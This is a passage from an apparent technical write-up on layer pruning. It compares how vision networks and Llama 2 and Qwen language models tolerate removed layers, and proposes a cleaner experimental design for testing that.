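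They tested this on a six-layer network that recognises handwritten digits. With all six layers, it was 98.9% accurate, compared with 99.1% for an ordinary network. With four layers removed, its accuracy was 93.9%, compared with 47.2% for the ordinary network and 67.5% for a third network trained by skipping random layers. All three had the same number of layers and nearly the same original accuracy, so the difference in how well they tolerated the removal came from training alone.

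The benefit was smaller on harder tasks. On a set of 100 image categories, removing four of six layers reduced accuracy from 45.8% to 23.3% in the network trained with the penalty, and from 42.3% to 11.9% in the ordinary network. On satellite images of clouds, the penalty lowered the accuracy of the full 12-layer network from 88.5% to 84.3%. These are small vision networks, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language models. But the results show why two language models with the same number of layers could tolerate pruning very differently.

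### Does "deep layers matter little" carry over?

On multiple-choice knowledge questions, the pruning result transfers reasonably well between model sizes within a family but poorly between families. Llama 2 models with 32, 40 and 80 layers could all lose about half their layers before their MMLU scores collapsed, which supports using the share of layers removed to convert the result between depths. Applying the Llama share to Qwen 14B would mean removing about 20 layers, but that model could lose only about 8.

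For mathematics and long reasoning, the claim is already false in models with 28 to 36 layers. There is little evidence from deeper models, but the immediate fall in GSM8K accuracy in Llama 2 70B suggests that it is false there too. Results for summarisation are mixed, as the 40-layer models kept much of their ability but the 32-layer models lost nearly all of it. Two depths are too few to extend that trend to 80 layers.

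A better test would remove the same share of layers from models of several sizes in one family, then score the solutions they generate to problems that every model could solve before pruning. Scores before healing would show what the original model relied on, and scores after the same amount of healing would show what the remaining layers could learn.
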